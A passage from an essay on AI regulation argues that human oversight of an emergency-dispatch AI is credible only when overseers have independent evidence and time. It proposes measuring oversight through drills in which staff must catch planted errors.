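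But the people who checked CLARKE were specialists, and they had a photograph of the road they were checking. The duty officer in the river town has no such photograph, because the flood is forecast for tomorrow. Oversight is therefore more credible when the overseer has separate evidence and enough time to use it, and a law could require both.

Green and his critics could settle part of the dispute by measuring how often overseers catch errors. *Article 14* requires effective oversight, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check for it. An inspector can confirm that an officer is on duty, has had training and can stop the system. Two dispatch centres could both pass that inspection, yet in a drill with 50 planted errors, staff might catch 40 at one centre and five at the other.
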